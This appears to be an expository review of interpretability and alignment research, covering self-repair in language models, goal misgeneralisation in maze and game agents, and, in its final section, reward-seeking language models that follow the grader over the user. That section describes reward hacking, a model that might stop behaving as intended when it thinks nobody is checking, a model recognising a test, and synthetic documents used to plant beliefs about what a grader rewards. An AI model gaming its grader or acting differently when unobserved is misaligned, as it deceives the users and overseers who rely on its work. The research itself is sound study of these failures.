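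When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads that had contributed little began copying the right name. They called these heads backup name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect using the margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Disabling all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, which reduced the odds in favour of "Mary" from about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers disabled the name movers but held the backups at their usual output, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Disabling both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

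### How much of the loss later parts make up

When part of a language model is disabled, later parts can compensate, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

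Wang and colleagues suggested that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still has backups, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single heads in several families of models and tested them on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

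$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found it in many later layers of every model they tested, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without the head. An average such as 70% is therefore a poor guide to how much self-repair will occur on any one input.

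### Where the compensation comes from

Part of the self-repair comes from heads that normally lower the answer's score. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that lowers a word's score when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", this counteracts a tendency to repeat "love" and helps the model predict "war". In the sentence about the drink, the same head lowers the score of "Mary". Disabling the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the head suppresses it less. This head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the name task.

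McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it themselves.

Even the final rescaling can look like repair, because disabling a head tends to shrink the running total and the model then scales up whatever is left. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the disabled head had contributed 0.5, and the rescaling multiplies everything by an extra 1.02. The new logit is $1.02 \times (15 - 0.5) = 14.79$, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure. They also found individual neurons that cancel part of what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron then subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes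 the subtraction, which lowers the logit by only 0.3.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) disabled ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and the rest of the model compensated by 0.97 logits. They attributed 0.32 of this to weaker suppression, 0.51 to the other heads and MLPs, and the remaining 0.14 or so to rescaling.

They also compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. In each, they disabled enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than it lost, while the largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about a quarter. Suppression heads normally subtracted 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so reducing that suppression could restore much less in the largest.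 Someone who used the smallest model to predict self-repair in the largest would have badly overestimated it.

### Finding a backup before it is needed

Gong and colleagues prove that it is sometimes impossible to identify backups by examining the intact model. A backup that has no effect until another part fails can look identical to an irrelevant part, both in its activity and in what happens when it alone is disabled.

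They therefore measured how much the effect of disabling each head grew once the name movers were removed, and ranked the heads by this increase. They scored the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking. This method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

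The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. Gong and colleagues used the method to predict which heads would contribute to the repair in 12 further cases, then tested the predictions on new prompts. Predicted and measured repair were positively correlated in 11 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Ablation as a dose

Ablation never occurs during training, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of pushing a model into states that no text would produce. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured how far different ablations push a model. They asked four models to judge whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

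Suppose such a neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. If a researcher replaces $a$ with some value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was. A dose of 0 puts it halfway between its values for the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them, and a dose of −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. If the neuron's activation is 6 for the original statement and 2 for the opposite one, setting it to zero is a dose of −2. If the activations are 6 and 5, the same ablation is a dose of −11, far beyond anything the pair would normally produce. Setting both neurons to zero therefore disturbs the second much more, relative to the signal it carried.

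Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. Between −1 and +1, the contribution $E$ of most parts followed a straight line:

$$E = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $b$ is the part's contribution when the neuron is neutral, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the part responds to the neuron's signal. A part with $b = 0.2$ and $\gamma = -0.5$ contributes −0.3 in the intact model, where $\lambda = 1$, and so opposes the verdict. At a dose of −1 it contributes 0.7. The part follows the same rule in both cases, though a researcher who saw only these two values might conclude that a backup had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight.

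The researchers tested 81 parts, of which 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the range of a part's responses. This is evidence that the response is smooth, but only between the measured points. Beyond −1, the responses levelled off, so the straight line gives little information about an ablation equivalent to a dose of −11.

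The model's weights alone also partly predicted how strongly each part would respond. A measure of how well a part was placed to read the neuron's output had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the strength of that part's response, but it could not predict whether the part would oppose or reinforce the neuron's signal.

Self-repair is still a measured effect despite this critique, since the output does fall by less than the disabled part had contributed. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, so most of it came from other parts of the model. They reject the idea that ablation activates a part that was previously idle. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads their method could reach fitted the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The backup heads that Gong and colleagues measured were already contributing 0.57 to the margin before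 the name movers were disabled, which also suggests that they were not idle.

The strength of a disturbance is not enough to predict which parts will respond. Gong and colleagues disabled other sets of three heads, chosen to change the output about as much as removing the name movers did. They then ranked heads by how much their effects grew, but this ranking identified the backups with an AUC of only 0.40. This result is compatible with the dose account, in which parts respond to a particular signal. Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly true-or-false verdicts and chose parts whose output favoured or opposed words related to truth, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

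### Recovering from damaged text

Unlike the experiments above, those in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) damaged the text, which is closer to what happens when a cue disappears in use. Garg and Beck first trained small transformers without MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training sequences were all clean, yet a ten-layer model still got about half its answers right when 40% of the numbers were corrupted.

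To find where the recovery happens, Garg and Beck ran the model on a corrupted sequence and replaced its internal activity at selected positions with the activity from the clean sequence. At the first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the right answer's score about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring intact positions had the larger effect, so information had moved away from the corrupted positions, much as a cue's influence spreads through an image classifier.

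Disabling half or all of the heads in a single layer left accuracy, averaged over layers, close to normal. Recovery therefore did not generally depend on heads in any one layer. It may have depended on redundancy in the text, because a few intact numbers are enough to infer the rule. If so, the model kept using the goal-relevant feature but read it from other positions.

Garg and Beck also tested five language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions. They deleted words, replaced them, scrambled their spelling or inserted irrelevant sentences, without changing the correct answer. They trained a linear probe on the model's activity after its first layer, at the end of the altered prompt, to predict whether the model would answer incorrectly. The probe's average AUC was 0.78. Flagging the 10% of prompts it rated riskiest caught 16%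 to 33% of the failures, depending on the model.

These scores combine mild and severe corruption, so the probe may have succeeded partly by detecting how corrupted the text was. In the number task, Garg and Beck controlled for this by comparing sequences with the same amount of corruption. The similarity between the model's activity on the clean and corrupted versions then predicted success with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95. That method requires the clean version, which a developer would not normally have.

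Garg and Beck used the slope of the model's response near the uncorrupted text to estimate the effect of full corruption. These estimates were least reliable when the model failed. In one comparison, their errors were about eight times as large for prompts the model got wrong as for those it got right. A developer who measures how a model responds to slight corruption may therefore misjudge its response to severe corruption.

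### Predicting correct answers from causal mechanisms

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether knowing how a model solves a task helps predict when it will fail on unfamiliar prompts. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

They began with a simple description of how to solve each task. For the sentence about Mary and John, the key step is to work out whether the answer is the first or the second name. To find where the model represents this, they copied activity from one prompt into another. If the copied activity represents "second name", the model's answer for the sentence about Mary and John should change from "Mary" to "John".

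Huang and colleagues then used two methods to predict whether the model's answers to new prompts were correct. *Counterfactual simulation* inserts the relevant activity from a new prompt into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. Suppose the model answers the new prompt with the first name. If the inserted activity also makes the model choose the first name in the familiar prompts, the method predicts that the answer to the new prompt is correct. If the inserted activity produces inconsistent answers, the method predicts an error.

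*Value probing* trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the value of the key step, such as "first" or "second", from the same activity. When the classifier is confident about a new prompt, the method predicts that the model will answer correctly. It needs less computation because it does not run the model again on the familiar prompts.

Huang and colleagues used five tasks. Besides the name task, the model had to judge whether a price falls between two bounds (PriceTag), supply facts (RAVEL), answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and follow an instruction (UnlearnHP). For each task, the researchers chose two ways of changing the prompts that left the task itself the same but lowered the model's accuracy. Translating the name task, for example, reduced accuracy from 98% to 83%.

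The researchers compared their methods with the model's confidence in its own answer and with an ordinary probe, trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using activity at the end of the prompt. The probe can use activity that plays no causal role in the answer. The table gives the AUC on familiar prompts, then after one of the two changes. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and 0.5 is again chance.

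| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| PriceTag, another currency format | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
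| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

On familiar prompts, the ordinary probe often matched or beat counterfactual simulation. After the changes, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings and improved the average AUC by about 14% over earlier methods. Value probing was much less consistent. Confidence scores still did better in some cases. When the researchers lengthened the UnlearnHP prompts, for example, one version of the confidence score reached 0.93, compared with 0.86 for counterfactual simulation.

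Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. The attention patterns in the bracket experiment are an exception, since they helped Li and colleagues predict behaviour that the patterns did not cause. But Li and colleagues compared many networks to predict which rule each would follow, while Huang and colleagues compared many prompts to predict whether one model would answer correctly.

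Predicting that the model will be wrong does not identify which feature it will follow instead. If the model answers "John", it may have chosen the most recent name, the most frequent name or a name at random. The method also has to run the model on each new prompt, so it can flag a likely error before anyone checks the answer but cannot predict behaviour on prompts nobody has written yet.

### Does a backup reveal the fallback?

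None of these experiments shows that a backup found by ablation predicts what a model will use when a cue is missing from its input, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Disabling the name movers leaves "Mary" and "John" in the sentence, and the heads that detect the repeated name still work. The backup heads use the same information to reach the same answer, so they are another route for the same feature. If the sentence no longer showed which name was repeated, the name movers and their backups would both lose the information they need.

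Ablation might be more informative if researchers removed the signal for a cue instead of disabling a few heads. Suppose a developer has trained many classifiers on Spanish code and English prose, and the code samples are also shorter. For each classifier that relies on language, the developer could find the internal activity that carries language and set it to zero on ordinary training examples. With that signal still off, the developer would remove the signals for code and length in turn, and predict that the classifier will fall back on the cue whose removal lowers the score more.

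The developer would record these forecasts, then test the classifiers on passages with no recognisable language, such as long snippets of code with one-letter variable names and very short prose passages with neutral symbols in place of words. In these passages, code and length point to different answers. The forecasts would be useful if they were right more often than predictions based only on which of the two features was stronger in the intact classifier. The developer would also repeat the test after neutralising an unrelated signal of similar size, to check whether the result depended on removing language or just on disturbing the model.

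## Which goal a maze agent pursues when its training cues separate

Unlike the classifiers in the earlier experiments, which gave one answer per input, an *agent* takes a series of actions, each of which changes what it observes next. Researchers often train agents by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding an agent whenever it reaches a piece of cheese in a maze. If the cheese is always in the same corner, going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward, just as language and code fit the same labels. Researchers can then move the cheese to see which goal the agent learned.

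*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* contrasts this with a loss of ability. It describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and received repeated penalties.

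Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal test. It compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. Either the agent is heading for some goal, or it is following a fixed rule with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent earns little reward and, on average,

$$p_{\text{goal}}(\tau) > p_{\text{rule}}(\tau)$$

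In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for its goal's old location was goal-directed. For an agent that had memorised a route and got lost when it started somewhere else, the probability was about 7%. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, so researchers usually infer an agent's goal from where it goes.

### The coin, the cheese and the keys

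Langosco and colleagues trained agents on simple video games that generate a new level each time, then changed one thing about the levels.

| Game | Training | Test | Typical behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, a platform game | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Runs to the end and ignores the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Goes to the corner |
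| Maze with a line | Yellow line anywhere | Yellow gem and red line | Goes to the yellow gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects every key before opening the last chest |

In the last game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Collecting every key was a good strategy when keys were scarce, but it wasted time when they were plentiful.

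The CoinRun result could mean that the agent learned to run right or that it learned to reach the wall, because the coin had always been next to a wall. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept running right all 114 times it got there. The network's second output, called the critic, estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. Someone who had used the critic to predict the agent's goal would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

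Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that were simpler than the intended goal or that came up more often during training. This helps explain the results, but it doesn't give the probability that an agent will learn any particular goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when two sufficiently different goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, some capable agent will do perfectly in training and then pursue the wrong one. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, which researchers have to estimate by training many agents.

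### One hundred agents with the same training

In the maze with two objects, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. This looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents to test that explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

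The researchers first found that shrinking the original images to the size the agent received made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler 5 × 5 maze in which both shapes stayed visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. Each agent then faced the same 1,000 test mazes.

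Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, their preferences varied much more. Many pursued the green line, while others still pursued the yellow gem, and most of the agents remained competent.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of the disagreement to how computers store colour. An agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green grid alone. A green line does not show up in the red grid, so an agent that uses that grid will go for the yellow gem. In the green grid, the line and the gem are equally bright, so an agent can tell them apart only by shape. An apparent preference for shape can therefore depend on an arbitrary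 choice between the two grids.

To check this, the researchers trained another 100 agents in mazes with plain black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in this test was a useful but imperfect predictor of its choice between a yellow gem and a red line, accounting for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem. At least one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which the colour grids alone do not explain.

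Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. If 1 in 512 runs produces such an agent, a developer who trains 100 agents has an 82% chance of never seeing one.

As with the bracket networks, a forecast based on the training procedure alone can therefore only give a probability. For the green line, even the most likely answer would be wrong for many agents. Langosco and colleagues had found consistent behaviour across several seeds, but agents may not be as consistent with a different pair of objects. Testing a particular trained agent on a few dozen mazes, however, would show which object it usually chooses.

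### An agent that pursues more than one goal

An agent need not pursue a single goal. In one game in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes it often caused a distribution shift itself by destroying all the monsters, which made shields useless. It then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, but gathered fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would have.

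Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a similar mixture in one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese appeared at random within the top-right 5 × 5 squares, and the agent had to find it there to earn the reward. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. In some mazes it reached neither.

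The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they called the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. They then fitted a statistical model to 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest, using three distances:

- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line
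- from the decision square to the cheese, along the path
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line

The model predicted correctly in 82.4% of the held-out mazes, which cut errors by about 38%. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. An agent trying only to reach the cheese quickly would not need the straight-line distance, given the path length. The researchers suggest that seeing the cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to pursue it.

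This forecast depended on first watching the agent in thousands of shifted mazes, and it only partly carried over to other agents. Mini and colleagues fitted the same model separately to 13 agents whose training regions ranged from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 squares. All 13 sought the cheese less often when it was further from the corner or further along the path. Straight-line distance from the decision square had no such effect in four agents. A developer could use these results to predict the direction of the corner and path effects in a new agent, but would have to measure their size.

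Mini and colleagues also found that, in a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activity covering the maze. When the researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 values by hand could send the agent towards a chosen part of the maze, although some places were harder to steer it to.

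The researchers then removed the cheese signal by recording the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracting the difference while the agent was running. This often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the agent fell back on heading towards the top right. In a few mazes, however, the subtraction and the hidden cheese led to different behaviour.

### Predicting preferences from training history

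In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict what an agent would pursue from only a description of its training. They trained agents in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes where each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, every other step carried a penalty of 0.1, and an episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached an object.

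The goal was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, coloured black, red or blue, giving 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of these agents for another 3 million steps on a second goal, which was always red or black, producing 96 two-stage agents. Training for another 190 agents included a distractor, an object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298 agents.

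For the tests, the researchers added green objects and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. They ran each agent for 100 maze episodes with each pair and recorded how often it reached one object, the other or neither.

Training did not determine how an agent trained on red crosses should choose between, say, a blue cross and a green ring, but the agents' choices were fairly coherent. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give every object an Elo-like score, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in the remaining pairs. The predictions were correct for 89.7% of these held-out pairs, excluding near ties. A list of scores therefore summarises an agent's preferences well, but obtaining the scores requires testing the agent first.

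Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Some agents were exceptions, such as one trained on red diamonds that strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Scimeca and colleagues had found that image classifiers relied mainly on colour, so a ranking of cues from one task may not hold in another.

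Early goals also had lasting effects. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, while its preference for the new feature remained weak. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than did an agent trained only on red crosses. This resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule, in which a learner learns little about a new signal if another signal already predicts the reward. It is also consistent with gradient starvation.

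### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young call their predictor *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of an agent's network with ten numbers, $w$, and simulates how training would change them. A list $\phi$ of ones and zeros describes each object, with a one for its colour and a one for its shape. The value of the object to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

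where $S$, the saliency matrix, controls how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability that the agent reaches $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}$$

The 1 in the denominator accounts for episodes in which the agent reaches neither object.

The simulation starts with all ten numbers equal and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most increases the probability of reaching the training goal. A second term, with strength $\tau$, favours some randomness in the agent's behaviour, so the adjustments stop when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If training has a second stage, the simulation continues from where the first ended.

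Without a distractor, a formula gives the numbers at the end of a completed stage:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot S w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi$$

The numerator is the gap between the goal's current value and its target, $1/\tau$. The formula makes the smallest change to $w$ that closes this gap. Geometrically, it projects $w$ onto the set of points where the goal has the target value.

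Suppose every shape has a saliency of 2 and every colour a saliency of 1, features do not affect one another, and all the numbers start at zero. If an agent trains on red crosses, the vector $S^T\phi$ has an entry of 1 for red and 2 for cross, and its squared length is $1^2+2^2=5$. Measured as fractions of the target value, the number for red becomes 1/5 and the number for cross becomes 2/5. Each feature contributes its number times its saliency to an object's value, so red contributes 1/5 and cross contributes 4/5. A blue cross therefore has 4/5 of the red cross's value, and a red ring has 1/5. Doubling the saliency of one of the goal's features quadruples its contribution relative to the other's, much as a feature's strength in a probe grows with the square of its effect on the activity.

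Brown and Young fitted a $\tau$ of about 0.70, which makes the target value 1.43. With the saliencies in this example, an agent choosing between a blue cross and a red ring would reach the cross about 57% of the time, the ring 24% and neither 18%.

Now suppose the same agent trains on red rings. A red ring already has 1/5 of the target value, so 4/5 is left to learn, and the ring shape receives 4/5 of that.

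| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Red crosses, then red rings | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Red rings only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

The two-stage agent would be more likely to choose a blue cross than a blue ring, even though its most recent goal was a ring. Reversing the order of training would reverse this preference. If the second goal had been a blue ring instead, it would have shared no features with the first, and the ring shape would have gained the full 0.80. The real agents showed the same pattern, with strong effects of order only when the two goals shared a feature.

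### How accurate the forecasts were

The predictor has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it to all the data, it identified the object an agent preferred in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near ties. When they compared only the two objects, leaving out the outcome of reaching neither, it was right 79.0% of the time. Both figures are for agents whose choices were used to fit the predictor. Holding out a quarter of the training histories made its probabilities only slightly less accurate.

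They also tested it on kinds of training they had not used to fit it. The table gives the average error as a KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies and is zero for a perfect forecast.

| Predictor | Fitted to one-stage training, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.185 | 0.154 |
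| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The predictor had about half the error of an uninformed guess on two-stage training and did slightly better on training with distractors. This is good evidence that measurements from simple training can help predict the result of more complicated training.

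On the full data, the version that ignored the order of the stages identified the preferred object 87.1% of the time, almost as often as the complete method (87.7%) and more often than the version that used only the last stage (77.3%). For these agents, knowing every goal an agent had trained on would help a developer much more than knowing the order of those goals. Order can still matter a great deal for a particular agent, as in the example with crosses and rings.

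Brown and Young trained only one agent on each history. The experiments with the yellow line suggest that another seed could sometimes produce different preferences, but the predictor gives the same forecast for every seed. All the agents used the same type of network and training algorithm, in the same kind of maze, with no more than two stages. The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which may not be true of more complicated goals.

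The predictor also needs data on each feature. No agent trained with circles or hollow diamonds, so the predictor's settings for those shapes came from the trained agents' choices. It could not have predicted how agents would respond to a shape it had no data on, such as a triangle. The same limitation applied to the strengths of text features.

### Rare levels that separate the goals

Developers can also change which goal an agent learns by including some training levels in which the goals conflict. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere. In the maze, agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region where the cheese could appear was quite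 large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a proportion $\alpha$ of training levels separate the two goals. An agent that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible in all the other levels, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training can stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, it can produce this agent whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. If 1% of levels separate the goals, for example, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average, which ordinary training might not correct.

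One proposal is to train on *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent actually gets. Minimax regret training tries to make the agent's largest regret as small as possible. If an agent that follows the proxy gets 0.8 less than the best possible reward in some level, its largest regret is at least 0.8, however rarely that level occurs. If an agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, its average reward on any mixture of those levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. The developer can use this method without knowing what the proxy is.

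The training program stores levels where the agent's regret seems high and returns to them often. A more advanced version also edits stored levels to make similar ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary training in three tasks: finding cheese that was usually in a corner, finding cheese that was usually on a dish, and opening chests with keys.

With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy goal until the share of training levels that distinguished it from the intended goal reached about 10% in the corner and chest tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. A threshold measured in one game could therefore be off by a factor of ten in another. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour at 1%. The version that edited levels and used the exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

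The researchers could compute exact regret only because they could calculate the best possible reward in these small mazes. The practical alternative was to estimate the best possible reward as the highest reward the agent had achieved in a level. In the chest task, this estimate was misleading because agents rarely did well by chance in the levels that mattered. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

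The methods also need a way to find levels that separate the goals. When the training data contained no such levels, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The reward must also be correct in those levels, because an adversary that finds rare situations will train the agent on whatever reward the developer specified for them.

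## Whether large language models follow the grader or the user

Developers train many large language models by reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that a program, called the *grader*, can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The grader usually rewards what the user wants, so a model that follows the grader and one that follows the user write the same code in training. Small game agents posed the same problem when the coin always lay at the end of the level, because reaching the coin and reaching the end required the same behavior. Researchers could see both of those goals on the screen, whereas the cues here are the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the user wants, which are more abstract.

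Game developers could separate the goals by moving the coin in some training levels. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains why a similar remedy may fail for language models. If the grader scores the new examples correctly, a model that follows the grader still earns full reward. If the grader scores them wrongly, training pushes the model away from what the user wanted.

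The study, by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each without the other. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of a grader. A coding model is seeking reward without hacking if it could write the expected test results straight into its program but doesn't because a grader would probably catch it. The coding model behaves as intended, but might stop if it concluded that nobody was checking.

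### Changing two beliefs at once

The simplest test would be to state in the prompt that the grader prefers one coding style and the user another. But a capable model may not believe the statement, or may realise it is being tested. In one transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the difference in preferences as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style.

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs through further training, with a method called *synthetic document finetuning*. A language model wrote thousands of news articles, memos and textbook passages set in a world where, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict these documents, as in pretraining. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

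Most of the experiments used three harmless choices of Python style: single or double quotation marks, a compact "list comprehension" or an explicit loop for building a list, and two ways of handling errors.

Changing only the belief about the grader gave ambiguous results, because a model that learns the grader likes list comprehensions may infer that users like them too and write them for the users' sake. The researchers saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described an invented EU law that required list comprehensions, the model reasoned that the leadership must support the law and started writing them. The documents could also make list comprehensions more salient, as OpenAI points out in its summary.

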